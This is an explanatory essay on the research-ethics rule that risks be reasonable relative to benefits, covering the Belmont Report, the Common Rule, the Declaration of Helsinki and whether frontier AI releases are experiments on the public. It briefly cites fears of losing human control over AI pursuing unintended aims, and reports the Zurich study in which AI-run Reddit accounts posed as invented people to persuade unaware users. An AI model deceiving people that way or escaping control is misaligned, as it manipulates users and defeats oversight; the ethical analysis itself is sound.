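# The requirement that research risks be reasonable relative to anticipated benefits, and whether it fits frontier AI

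## The requirement and the texts that set it

Research on human beings must have risks that are reasonable relative to its anticipated benefits. Before trying a drug, an operation or a psychological procedure on people, a researcher has to show that the study is worth the harm it may do, either because the participants may benefit or because others will benefit from its findings. The participants' consent is not enough. A committee must also judge whether it is reasonable to invite them, and it can refuse a study even if everyone invited would have joined.

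Three texts state the requirement. The National Commission, which the US Congress set up in 1974, derives it from ethical principles in the *Belmont Report* (1979). The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects, makes it a legal condition for research that federal agencies support. The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) is the latest version of the principles for medical research that the association first adopted in 1964. Which of the three texts one applies makes a difference for some studies, but not for most.

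### Review boards, informed consent and minimal risk

A review board makes this judgment. In the United States it is formally called an institutional review board (IRB), and it usually belongs to the university or hospital where the research takes place. Under the rules of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS 1981), a board had at least five members from more than one profession. At least one had to have mainly nonscientific concerns, and at least one had to have no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a study had to stay out of its review. The board could approve a study, demand changes or turn it down. It reviewed each study again at least once a year and could stop one that had brought unexpected serious harm. The institution could decline to run a study that the board had approved, but it could not run one that the board had rejected.

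The World Medical Association calls the same kind of body a research ethics committee. Its 2024 declaration requires the committee to have at least one member from the general public and enough independence to resist pressure from the researcher or the sponsor.

Informed consent is a person's agreement to take part, given freely and with an understanding of what taking part involves. The National Commission divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. A doctor might tell a patient what doctors customarily tell patients, or what a reasonable patient would want to know before treatment. The commission thought a research subject might want to know considerably more, because the subject is in essence a volunteer who takes on risks that his or her own care does not require. It therefore proposed the standard of a "reasonable volunteer". The World Medical Association's *Declaration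 of Helsinki* (1964) kept responsibility with the researcher even after the subject had consented, and the 2024 version still does.

A board may relax some of these protections when a study poses no more than minimal risk. The National Commission's report on review boards (Federal Register, 1978) defined minimal risk as the harm or discomfort that normal people ordinarily meet in daily life or in a routine medical or psychological examination. The commission's examples of procedures that might qualify included collecting nail clippings and drawing up to 450 millilitres of blood over six weeks from a healthy adult. A single experienced reviewer can approve certain kinds of minimal-risk study without a meeting of the board, though HHS did not let such a reviewer reject one. According to *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (Congressional Research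 Service, 2026), the board may also waive informed consent, but only if it finds that the risk is minimal, that the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and that the research is not practicable without it.

A board may still approve a study with far more than minimal risk if the expected benefits justify the risk. The texts have used different wording over the years for how to judge whether they do.

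### From Nuremberg to "reasonable"

In 1947, *The Nuremberg Code* set standards for the war crimes trials of physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its second point requires that an experiment yield results "for the good of society" that no other method could provide. The sixth caps the risk at the level "determined by the humanitarian importance of the problem", and the fifth deals separately with experiments likely to kill or disable. Neither the second point nor the sixth mentions benefit to the person under experiment, which is understandable given the crimes on trial. The cap in the sixth point depends on the importance of the problem, not on how much the experiment would do to solve it. A cancer experiment that would do little to solve the problem would easily pass the sixth point, and would have to be ruled out under others, such as the third,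 which requires that the anticipated results justify the experiment.

In 1964 the World Medical Association added the subject's own benefit to the comparison. Doctors were to compare the risks of every project with the foreseeable benefits "to the subject or to others", and research was legitimate only if the importance of its objective was "in proportion to the inherent risk to the subject". The association also distinguished research meant to treat a patient from purely scientific research. A doctor could combine research with a patient's care only to the extent that the research's therapeutic value for that patient justified it. The 1964 text was guidance for individual doctors, who did the weighing alone. The next version (World Medical Association, 1975) required researchers to send their plan to an independent committee for comment and guidance.

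The phrase "in proportion" survived that revision and was still in the World Medical Association's 1989 text, but stricter wording has since replaced it. Paragraph 16 of the 2024 declaration permits research only if the importance of the objective "outweighs the risks and burdens" to the participants. The older wording allowed larger risks for more important purposes, but it did not require the importance of the purpose to exceed the risk. Before a study begins, paragraph 17 requires researchers to compare the predictable risks and burdens to the individuals and groups involved with the foreseeable benefits to them and to others affected by the condition under study. Once the study is under way, paragraph 18 requires researchers to consider whether to continue, change or stop it if the risks turn out to outweigh the potential benefits or if the results are already conclusive.

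American regulators moved the other way, loosening a requirement that benefits outweigh risks. In 1973 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (DHEW), the predecessor of HHS, proposed that a committee confirm that either the potential benefits to the individual or the importance of the knowledge outweighed the risks. The final regulation, DHEW's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1974), instead had the committee add the subject's own benefit to the value of the expected knowledge, and required the risks to be "so outweighed" by the total that it was right to let the subject accept them. Adding the two made approval easier, since two modest benefits could together outweigh risks that neither outweighed alone. But the words "so outweighed" made the test stricter, because benefits that barely exceeded the risks might not be enough.

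Some commenters on the draft opposed such a test, arguing that the committee should only make sure that the subject was fully informed, then leave the choice to the subject. DHEW replied that people with the expertise to recognise a study's risks and probable benefits should weigh them before deciding whether to let the subject accept the risks. Every later version of the requirement has kept this paternalist element.

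The present American wording comes from the National Commission's report in the Federal Register of November 1978. The commission recommended that boards approve research only if they find its risks "reasonable in relation to" what the subjects may gain and how much the knowledge matters. Its comment on the recommendation contains a probable reason for dropping "outweighed": the harms and benefits of a study may not be quantifiable, and finding that one outweighs the other seems to require a common scale. The commission instead wanted a systematic evaluation in which the board also sets out the alternatives to a procedure and the harms and benefits of each.

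It gave two examples of an unreasonable relation. In one, an alternative procedure would carry less risk with the same likelihood of benefit. In the other, a procedure puts subjects at high risk with no great likelihood of benefiting them directly. The second example is hard to reconcile with the recommendation, under which the importance of knowledge also counts. Read strictly, the example would rule out high-risk research on healthy volunteers, however important the knowledge gained.

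The commission thought that what counts as "reasonable" should vary with the risk and the subjects. As the risk rises, or as illness or confinement makes the subjects more vulnerable, the board should take over more of the decision from them. Where the risk is not significant, a board should not block a study merely because it finds the science marginal. Where the subjects are normal adults, the board's main job is to make sure they get enough information, unless the risk is extremely unreasonable.

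HHS adopted the recommendation in January 1981, despite objections that are still the obvious ones. One commentator pointed out that the test calls for a value judgment, which different boards would make differently. Another argued that one can assess a risk only against what would otherwise happen to the person. Several found the wording vague. The department replied that the analysis was necessary to ensure that the harms were reasonable in relation to the expected gains, and that it would also help boards check what subjects were being told. That is a fair defence of having a test, but it does not meet the first objection, because two boards can disagree about the same protocol while both apply the rule correctly.

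In 1991 fifteen other federal departments and agencies adopted the core of the HHS regulation, which became known as the Common Rule. Section 111 lists the conditions for approval. The Justice Department's version, published in the eCFR as *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, requires risks to be "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects", and to the importance of the knowledge that the study may reasonably be expected to produce. It also tells boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge. The 2018 Common Rule, which agencies published in January 2017 and researchers had to follow from January 2019, did not change this comparison. According to the Congressional Research Service, its main changes concerned research on stored biological samples and identifiable private information.

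HHS is preparing another revision. Avi Blizovsky (2026), in *The Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Research on Human Beings*, an article in Hebrew, reported in early October that HHS intends to exempt more low-risk research from review, clarify the term "undue influence" and make it easier to change a study in trivial ways. HHS says this would cut paperwork and let boards concentrate on riskier studies, but acknowledges that some research would get less oversight. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter article hostile to the plan, quotes the administration's view that the present framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". When Blizovsky's article appeared, HHS had not published the wording of the new exemptions, so it was unclear which studies would escape review. The list of intended changes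 did not include the risk-benefit criterion.

### Beneficence in the Belmont Report

The regulations set the test with little argument for it, but the Belmont Report supplies one. The report grew out of a four-day meeting that the same National Commission held in February 1976 at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center, and out of the commission's monthly deliberations over nearly four years. It bases research ethics on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. It derives the weighing of risks and benefits from beneficence, and informed consent mainly from respect for persons.

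The commission used "beneficence" to mean an obligation, though the word often means kindness beyond what duty demands. It expressed the obligation in two rules: do not harm, and "maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms". The rules can conflict. Claude Bernard, the nineteenth-century French physiologist, had extended "do no harm" from medicine to research. He held that one should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others, a standard that would rule out a good deal of research.

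The commission replied that even avoiding harm requires knowing what is harmful, and that finding out may expose people to risk. Doctors also have a duty to benefit their patients, and learning what benefits them may carry risk too. A rule against all risk would therefore defeat its own purpose, because doctors would go on harming patients out of ignorance. The remaining question is when the benefits justify the risks.

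The reply succeeds against a ban on risk, but Bernard objected to injuring one person for the sake of others. A follower of his could accept that medicine needs risky research and still ask why this particular person should bear the risk. The commission did not claim to have settled that question. It conceded that research exposing children to more than minimal risk, with no immediate prospect of direct benefit to them, remained a difficult case. Some people thought such research inadmissible, others replied that forbidding it would deprive future children of great benefits, and the commission left the disagreement open.

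The commission was equally cautious about the language of weighing. It noted that the common terms "balanced" and "a favorable ratio" are metaphors, which draw attention to how hard precise judgment is. The phrase "risk and benefit" is also uneven, since a risk is the possibility of a harm, whereas a benefit is the good thing itself and carries no probability. The proper comparison is between the probability and size of the possible harms and those of the hoped-for benefits. A board can rarely calculate this, but it can still work systematically. It should first check whether the study's assumptions are valid, then distinguish the nature, probability and magnitude of each risk, and then test the investigator's estimates against known facts and other studies.

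The commission ended with five considerations that any judgment about whether research is justified should reflect:

1. Brutal or inhumane treatment of subjects is never justified.
2. Researchers should reduce risks to those the objective requires, and should ask whether they need human subjects at all.
3. Where a study carries a significant risk of serious impairment, the board should be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification. Usually that means a likely benefit to the subject, or in rare cases participation that is manifestly voluntary.
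4. Researchers who want to involve vulnerable people must show that involving them is appropriate.
5. The documents and procedures for obtaining consent must set out the relevant risks and benefits in full.

Little of this involves weighing risks against benefits. The ban on inhumane treatment holds however large the benefit, and the duty to remove unnecessary risk applies even to a study whose benefits far exceed its risks. A board that checked only whether benefits outweighed risks would skip most of what the commission intended.

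### Where the three texts differ

| Text | Whose risks | Set against which benefits | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belmont Report | Subjects, with special weight; also their families and society at large | Benefit to the subject and knowledge for society | The benefits must justify the risks; no fixed threshold |
| Common Rule, section 111 | Subjects | Benefit to subjects, if any, and the importance of the knowledge | Risks must be "reasonable in relation to" the benefits |
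| Declaration of Helsinki, 2024 | Participants (paragraph 16); also groups involved in the research (paragraph 17) | Importance of the objective (16); benefits to participants and to others affected by the condition (17) | The importance of the objective must outweigh risks and burdens |

An invented case shows how the differences can matter. Suppose a team wants to take blood samples from 200 adults in a small, named community and look for genetic variants linked to alcohol dependence. All 200 consent. Drawing blood poses minimal risk, the team will keep the data secure, and the participants stand to gain nothing. But the published result could stigmatize the whole community, including people who declined to take part.

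A board that applies the Common Rule counts the risks to the 200 from the needle, a possible data leak and any stigma the study itself may bring on them. It may well find these reasonable in return for useful knowledge about a serious condition. Harm to the neighbours who declined does not count, because they are not subjects. The long-range effects clause would exclude harm from a later public policy based on the findings, even harm to the 200. Under paragraph 17 of the Declaration of Helsinki, the committee has to assess the risk to the community as a group, and it has grounds to refuse if the community already faces discrimination and would get little from the findings. A committee could also read the declaration narrowly, since the decisive test in paragraph 16 mentions only participants. The Belmont Report would let a board count harm to the neighbours, though with less weight than harm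 to the subjects, but it provides no threshold for deciding.

The standard of comparison can also affect whether a study is approved. If the study used a lumbar puncture, which takes fluid from around the spinal cord, instead of the blood sample, and carried no risk of stigma, reviewers might think the knowledge worth about as much as the risk. An American board could call that risk reasonable, but a committee bound by paragraph 16 could not approve the study, because the objective must outweigh the risks.

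### The comparison with frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building and releasing them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of that work. Researchers fear that it could lead to catastrophes, including biological weapons made with a model's help, very large cyberattacks, and a loss of human control over systems that pursue aims nobody intended. In 2023 the heads of all three companies signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics compare this work with research on people because the companies release systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, learn what the systems do partly by watching them in use, and so put at risk even people who have never used them. The critics say that these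 people have not given informed consent, and that no review board has weighed the risk for them, which leaves a company that expects to profit to weigh it. The comparison is imperfect, because a clinical trial has a written protocol, a hypothesis and a list of participants, and the release of an AI model may have none of these.

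## Deciding whether an activity is research and who its subjects are

A review board weighs risks against benefits only after someone has decided that an activity is research and that it has human subjects. An activity that doesn't meet both definitions needs no board review or consent form, however dangerous it is. In the United States, the institution proposing the work usually decides, and the head of the federal agency concerned has the final say. This is a legal decision, whereas people who call frontier AI an experiment on the public are mostly making a moral claim, which could be right even if no research regulation applies.

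### The five conditions in the Common Rule

The Common Rule covers an activity only if it meets five conditions. One is that the activity must be a systematic investigation, which can include development, testing and evaluation. A doctor who gives two doses to alternate patients and compares the results is investigating systematically, but a doctor who tries an unusual dose on one patient and notes what happens is not.

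The investigation must also be "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The rule does not define generalizable knowledge, but boards usually take it to mean conclusions that hold beyond the people or institution studied. The word "designed" makes the purpose decisive. A hospital that counts its infections to find out which of its wards needs cleaning is not doing research, but it would be if it wanted to learn whether a cleaning method works in hospitals generally, even if the nurses did the same things. A company that happens to learn something generally true while selling a product has not done research under this definition.

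The agencies also do not count four kinds of activity as research: journalism, history and similar work about particular people; disease surveillance by or for a public health authority; collecting evidence for criminal justice; and operations that support national security. The surveillance exclusion covers tracking injuries from consumer products, but only if a public health authority runs, requests or authorizes the tracking. A company that decides by itself to monitor harm from its product cannot rely on this exclusion.

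A human subject must be a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information. Someone harmed by the research but not studied in it is therefore not a subject. If a participant in a vaccine trial infects his sister, the trial has put her at risk, but she becomes a subject only if the researchers collect information about her too.

Whether someone is a human subject also depends on how the investigator gets the information. One way is to intervene, which includes manipulating the person's surroundings for research, or to interact, which includes merely communicating with them. The other is to obtain, use, study, analyze or generate identifiable private information. Information is private if the person reasonably expected that nobody was observing or recording, or supplied it for a specific purpose and expected it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. It is identifiable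 if the investigator can readily work out whose it is. A researcher who reads only public posts or records that contain no names usually has no human subjects. The agencies must reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years, with help from experts in matching data to people.

The last condition is a federal connection. HHS teaches researchers that the rule applies to research that a participating agency conducts or supports, and the rule's text also includes research that such an agency otherwise regulates. Marshall University's *What is human subject research?* explains that the Food and Drug Administration has its own definitions of research and subject. The FDA applies them to trials of drugs and medical devices, regardless of who pays. So a company that uses its own money to test something other than a drug or device is normally outside the federal rules, even if a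 university would need approval for the same test. However, the Common Rule leaves in place any state law that gives subjects more protection.

### Research, practice and social experiments in the Belmont Report

The National Commission had doctors in mind when it distinguished research from practice. The Belmont Report defines practice as interventions designed solely to improve the well-being of an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and permit conclusions, usually described in a formal protocol that sets an objective and a procedure for reaching it. Because a doctor can do both at once, for instance by treating patients in a study of the treatment, the commission adopted the rule that an activity with any element of research should undergo review.

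Novelty alone does not turn practice into research. A surgeon who departs from the accepted technique because she thinks it will help the patient is still practising medicine, even if her colleagues call the operation experimental. But she could then keep performing an untested operation on patient after patient without anyone finding out whether it works. The commission therefore advised that radically new procedures undergo formal research early on to determine whether they are safe and effective. It made medical practice committees responsible for insisting on this.

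The commission's advice is more demanding than the legal definition. Under the Common Rule, a person who isn't trying to learn anything general is not doing research, so a procedure can fall outside the rule because nobody is trying to learn its effects. The commission thought somebody has a duty to find out what a radical innovation does.

It did not extend that duty to society at large. In a footnote to the same advice, the third in the report, the commission wrote that the problems of social experimentation may differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research. It "specifically declines to make any policy determination" about social experimentation, and left the problem to a successor body. The question was a practical one at the time, because American governments and researchers were testing new welfare payments and health insurance terms on thousands of families.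 Critics who cite the Belmont Report against AI companies are applying it to the kind of case that the commission set aside.

### Medicaid co-payments, Facebook and Reddit

A court had already heard such a case. In 1975 Georgia wanted to charge people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for the poor, a small part of the cost of their care, with fees of $2 for most visits to a doctor and up to $25 for the first day in hospital. The state hoped this would reduce the use of "marginally needed" care. Federal law forbade such charges for the poorest recipients, but the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare could waive the ban for demonstration projects and did so for Georgia. The state certified that the project involved no human subjects, and recipients sued.

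In *Crane v. Mathews* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia upheld the Secretary's waiver but ruled that the project did involve human subjects. The regulation did not then define the term, so the court took a definition from Donald Chalkley, who administered the regulation and had helped draft it: a human subject is someone "who is deliberately and personally imposed upon". Chalkley and the department thought this covered the project's surveys of doctors and patients, which might cause shame or embarrassment, but not the fees, which imposed only a financial burden. The judge found that this distinction "defies logic". A family that must choose between a doctor's visit and other basic needs is imposed upon at least as much as one answering a questionnaire.

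The department also argued that the fees put nobody at risk. The court replied that risk was a separate question for the review board. When the department wrote the regulation, it had rejected a draft that would have covered only activities in which subjects "may be at risk". If risk were decided before review, an institution could skip review by declaring its own project safe. The court gave Georgia 45 days to submit the fees for board review and act on the board's recommendations, or else stop charging the fees.

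The judge limited the ruling to research and related activities that the department supported, so it did not cover every government program that tests whether a fee or a tax changes behavior. Galblum (1978), in *Health Care Cost Containment Experiments*, compared the Georgia case with challenges to similar experiments in California and New York. Those experiments went ahead because the Secretary had judged them helpful to the aims of the Social Security Act. The Georgia plaintiffs had also invoked the rules on human subjects.

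Their victory did not last. *Waiver of Requirements as Applied to Medicaid Demonstration Projects Involving Cost-Sharing* (1982) lifted the rules from projects like Georgia's because HHS thought it impractical to get informed consent from so many participants. Eighteen days later, HHS's *Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects* (1982) proposed a wider exemption for projects under the Social Security Act and similar laws. The final rule, in the Federal Register of March 4, 1983, dropped board review for such projects as an "unnecessary layer" and required written consent only where the Secretary found a danger to participants' physical, mental or emotional well-being. The department exempted the projects because it judged review too burdensome, not because anyone had shown that they were not research. The present Common Rule still exempts many studies of public benefit programs.

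The difficulty in Facebook's case was who had funded the research. In 2014 Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published a study of whether emotions spread through social networks. For one week in January 2012, the company had altered the news feeds of 689,003 people, showing some of them fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the opposite happened in the other group. The users did not know about the study, but the researchers treated agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent.

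The study meets the first four conditions easily. It was a planned comparison, it aimed at a general conclusion about human emotion, and Facebook manipulated the surroundings of living people to see what they would write. But Facebook was a private company using its own money. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided its board did not need to review the study, because Facebook had collected the data and the academics had seen only results.

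State law may close this gap. A 2002 Maryland law requires anyone who conducts research on human subjects to follow the federal rules, regardless of who funds it. In 2014, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland, argued that Facebook had broken this law. Facebook disagreed. If they were right, the law would also apply to an AI company that runs such studies on users in Maryland.

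Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment that was clearly research rather than ordinary business. They used AI-controlled accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. For some comments, the researchers first used a language model to guess the recipient's age, gender and politics from that person's earlier posts. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI, and its users did not know they were arguing with software.

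This was systematic research on persuasion, and the researchers' accounts communicated with living people, which makes those people subjects under the American definition. The Common Rule applies to work abroad only if a US agency conducts, supports or regulates it, so it would not normally cover a Swiss university's study. Classifying the study as research brought the plan before a university ethics committee beforehand but gave the subjects little protection. The committee advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to obey the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. When the forum's moderators complained, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. The moderators made the study public in April 2025, and the researchers then decided not to publish.

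The subjects were the people whose opinions the researchers tried to change with the accounts. Many others read the same comments, and the false life stories may have misled some of them, but they would be subjects only if the researchers also collected information about them.

### Three activities that people call AI experiments

In the debate about AI, "experiment" refers to at least three different activities, and the conditions in the Common Rule give a different result for each.

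AI companies run A/B tests on their users. A company may show one version of a model to half of its users and another version to the rest, then measure which group is more likely to come back the next day. The comparison is systematic, and the company changes what people see in order to record what they do. Whether it aims at generalizable knowledge depends on the question. If the company only wants to know which version to sell, it is seeking knowledge for its own use, like the hospital counting its own infections. A test of whether a friendlier chatbot makes lonely people lonelier would be research on almost any reading, especially if the company published it.

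The information must also be about a person. Checking how many of a model's answers on tax law were correct is a study of the model, even if real people asked the questions. In *LLMs beyond the lab* (2025), Joost Mollen, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, mentions a study in which researchers sent 112 Harvard students phishing emails written by people, language models or both, and measured which emails fooled them. That is more clearly research on human subjects, and of an ordinary kind. If an AI company ran the same test on its customers at its own expense, the test would meet every condition except federal involvement.

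A release from which the developer learns is harder to classify. The company releases the model mainly to sell it and would do so even if it learned nothing. But it also keeps logs, looks for failures, and uses what it finds to train the next model. Under Belmont's rule that any element of research calls for review, a reviewer could treat the study of the logs as research and the sale as business. The subjects would then be the users whose conversations the company studies, if it can identify them. If it removes the names first, it may have no subjects, although the release is just as risky as before. A reviewer could also count the release itself as an intervention for research purposes, which would make every user whose responses the company analyzes a subject. This reading is strained when the company's main purpose is commercial, but more natural when it releases a preview to a few thousand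 people specifically to see what goes wrong.

Finally, "experiment" can refer to the whole enterprise of building more capable AI. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, used the word this way when it called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's new model, for at least six months. Training such a system is systematic, and the developers certainly learn general things from it, though mostly about models. Nobody is obtaining information about the billions of people who might suffer if a model helped to cause a catastrophe, so they do not meet the definition of human subjects, regardless of who funds the work.

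Some people in the training data might count as subjects if the data included their identifiable private messages and the developer used those messages for research. The rules would then cover them because of what the company knows about them, but would still not cover people who fear only what its model might do. Existing research rules offer almost no legal route to reviewing catastrophic risk, and federal funding would not change that.

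### The case for calling it research without consent

The moral case does not depend on that legal result. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made an early version of it shortly after GPT-4's release, in response to Lizka's post about the model. The commenter, an academic at an American university, would have needed a board's approval to study the behavior of as few as ten people. Without any such review, OpenAI was collecting detailed personal data from over 100 million users, some of whom were asking about their own illnesses. The commenter thought an honest consent form would warn users that their data might help to build systems that take their jobs, spread propaganda or endanger humanity.

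The comparison is strong where a company studies its users, since having more subjects is hardly a reason for less oversight. Other parts of the comment are weaker. It suggests that OpenAI might have broken the Common Rule if it had ever received federal research money, but the rule applies to the research that an agency supports, so an old grant for other work would not make it cover a commercial product. The comment also counts a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as generalizable knowledge, but the Belmont Report's examples of such knowledge are theories, principles and statements of relationships. Parameters that make a product work seem closer to a recipe, although what the company learns about how people use the product could well qualify.

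Linnet Taylor, a professor at Tilburg University, thinks the definition of experimentation is out of date. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, she describes generative AI as an extreme case of a practice that was already common. Instead of testing products before release, software companies began releasing them in "continual beta" and changing them while watching people use them. Other firms and agencies tried out biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, or gave families free housing in exchange for joining permanent marketing research. Generative AI goes further because companies are building it into software that people can hardly avoid. There is no longer a boundary between a test site and the rest of the world, and an experiment can no longer be assumed to affect a single, visible group.

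Taylor wants sectors, disciplines and regulators to update the definition of experimentation to include digital and data-driven testing. She objects that much current regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety when they are the ones being experimented on. Her examples of harm include students cheating and lawyers filing briefs with invented citations, but she worries more that AI weakens the shared standards by which people decide what is real. These harms come from using AI, and many would occur even if no company recorded anything. Her argument is strongest for products that companies keep changing in response to users, because the companies are then learning from the same use that exposes people to harm.

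Mollen (2025) makes the most careful argument in *Prototype Ethics*, a thesis that includes his 2024 article on the subject. He starts from what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls the boundary problem of research ethics, the question of why an activity should face stricter ethical demands merely because it is research. For example, a scientist needs approval for an interview that a journalist can conduct without it. Mollen points out that the rules also differ within research, since scientists must submit to review while companies and police forces that test technology on the public often don't have to. He considers four possible reasons for this difference and rejects them all.

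One possible reason for reviewing scientists' research but not other tests is that the unreviewed tests are less risky. Mollen gives counterexamples, including the experimental Uber vehicle that killed a pedestrian and a Dutch police trial of crime-predicting software that Amnesty International criticized for violating human rights. Another possible reason is that tests in public places need less protection, because people there have limited control over who observes them. But scientists' research in public places is still reviewed. The goal of the work can't explain the difference either, since universities do commercial research and companies try to solve social problems.

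The remaining reason is the researcher's professional role, which may carry special duties because scientists depend on public money and public trust. Mollen replies that companies also need trust and test on public roads, and that public bodies often run policy experiments with public money and no ethical review. He also rejects letting the strictness of the rules depend on which professions have been willing to accept them, since medical researchers did not readily accept theirs either.

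Mollen's argument shows that the present line is hard to defend, but not where it should go. Relaxing the rules for universities would also remove the inconsistency, and some critics of review boards favor this. His reply about risk is also incomplete. Dangerous tests exist on both sides of the line, but a regulator might still treat the two groups differently if one were much more dangerous on average, and Mollen does not claim to have the figures. He also does not claim that review would have prevented the harms he describes. He seems right to argue that people facing similar risks in similar tests should have similar protection, and that those who would exempt companies have to explain what makes company tests different.

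Mollen's conclusion is narrower than critics of AI sometimes need. He writes about research under real-world conditions, such as a trial of a language model in a school or government office, and expressly sets aside the idea that technology as such is a social experiment. He also denies that the old rules can simply carry over, because researchers who run tests in uncontrolled places often can't tell who their subjects are. *Prototype Ethics*, which he wrote with a co-author, gives a different account of what happens to those people. A real-world test "couples" two options, so that a person can no longer use a street or a website without also taking part in the test. How morally serious this is depends on how much the person needs the street or the website, how bad the test is, and how much control she has over the connection. On this account, a casual user of a chatbot has a weaker complaint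 than a worker whose employer makes her use it, even if the company collects the same data about both.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reached a more drastic conclusion without relying on consent. In *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?*, Yampolskiy (2013) argued that research towards artificial general intelligence, AI able to solve problems in any domain, is unethical because it could lead to human extinction and because the machine itself might suffer. He compared it with human cloning and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He proposed that review boards of AI experts, modeled on those in medicine, decide whether a project might produce such a system. If it might, he thought the state should withhold funding or ban the work, with a possible exception for safety research. His argument depends on how great the danger is,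 not on whether anyone is a research subject. If he is right about the danger, the argument would apply equally to a secret project from which nobody learned anything.

### The case against the label

This is close to the philosopher Martin Peterson's objection to treating new technologies as social experiments. Sociologists and philosophers have proposed that view since the 1980s, and Ibo van de Poel has worked out conditions under which such an experiment would be acceptable. As Mollen reports it, Peterson finds the label essentially irrelevant. A release that exposes people to a serious risk without good reason is wrong whether or not it is an experiment, and calling a release an experiment does not make it wrong if the risk is small and the benefits are large. Either way, one has to examine the risks, the benefits and the choices people had.

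Hansson and others make a different objection, that using "experiment" this broadly leaves the word with no analytical value. A new tax, a new school curriculum and a change in the speed limit all have uncertain effects on people who did not agree to them, and the government will learn from the results. If all of these are experiments, the word no longer identifies anything that could justify a special system of review. An experiment in the stricter sense involves someone intervening to find something out, and most of what AI companies do to the general public does not fit that description.

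On a third view, a release is just a product. A car maker watches how a new car performs on the road and uses complaints to improve the next one, but nobody asks a review board to approve the car. Product-safety rules and liability law deal with the danger, and customers can decide not to buy. The Belmont Report gives this view some support, since it says that novelty does not make something research. European law also distinguishes between testing and selling. The EU's AI Act sets conditions for testing high-risk AI in the real world outside a supervised scheme. They include informed consent, extra protection for vulnerable people, deletion of data after withdrawal, and a registered plan with goals and a duration, according to Mollen. These research protections apply to private companies whether or not they receive public funding. They cover tests before a system goes on the market, and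 different duties apply afterwards.

The product view works well for a car because engineers can learn most of what they need to know before the car is sold. Mollen argues that this is much less true of language models. Standard tests may cover only the abilities that testers already know about, and good laboratory results may not carry over to a school or a bank. Some effects, such as lost jobs, do not show up in tests of the model at all. If developers can discover important dangers only by letting people use a model, the first users are taking part in safety testing, regardless of the contract. The release would then be comparable to the radically new operation in the Belmont Report. That suggests a limited, formal test before general release, which someone outside the company could require.

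Peterson's objection is largely right about the enterprise as a whole, but less so about tests on users. When a company gives people a worse or riskier version of a product to learn something, it uses them for a purpose that they do not know about and may not share. That is a reason to tell them and ask for their agreement even when the risk is small, and a description of the case only in terms of harms and benefits would leave it out. A release falls somewhere between the enterprise as a whole and a test on users, depending on how much the company relies on its users to discover what the model does. Someone who has never used AI has a different complaint, which is that companies have exposed her to a risk. She would have the same complaint if they were learning nothing from it.

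## Deciding whose risks count

When weighing a study's risks, a review board ignores harm that would have happened without the study and most harm that may come from what other people later do with the findings. The US rules also contain little about people who are not research subjects but whom a study puts at risk. These limits matter little in a trial of a new painkiller, but they exclude most of the harms people fear from frontier AI.

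### The risks that a board weighs

Under Section 111 of the Common Rule, a board counts only the risks that the research adds, not the risks of treatment that subjects would receive anyway. Suppose cancer patients will have chemotherapy whether or not they join a trial, and the trial adds two biopsies. The board weighs the risks of the biopsies but not those of the chemotherapy. The rule is harder to apply if the trial randomly assigns patients to one of two standard chemotherapies. Every patient would have faced the risks of one or the other, but the trial determines which. If a patient does badly on a drug that her own doctor would not have chosen, the research arguably harmed her.

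Before weighing risks against benefits, the board must make sure that the researchers have minimized the risks. Their procedures must fit a sound design and not expose subjects to unnecessary risk. Where appropriate, they should use procedures that the subjects are already undergoing for diagnosis or treatment. If the cancer patients need a biopsy for their own care, the researchers could ask for part of that sample instead of taking another.

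The board then weighs any remaining risk of harm, whether or not the harm is physical. The Belmont Report also lists psychological, legal, social and economic harm, so the risk that a subject will lose her job because of a leaked record is a research risk.

### The long-range effects clause

The paragraph on risks and benefits in section 111 ends with the long-range effects clause. Under this clause, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The clause has been in the regulation since HHS revised it in 1981. Michigan State University's *Risk Benefit Ratio*, a page of its manual for researchers, reproduces the clause from the 2018 version of the regulation.

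The example about public policy suggests that one reason for the clause is to protect academic freedom. A study of whether long prison sentences deter crime might lead a legislature to lengthen them. If a board could count the extra years in prison as a risk, its members could block the study because they disliked the policy its results might support. Blocking it would not make the subjects any safer, since they might only have to answer a questionnaire.

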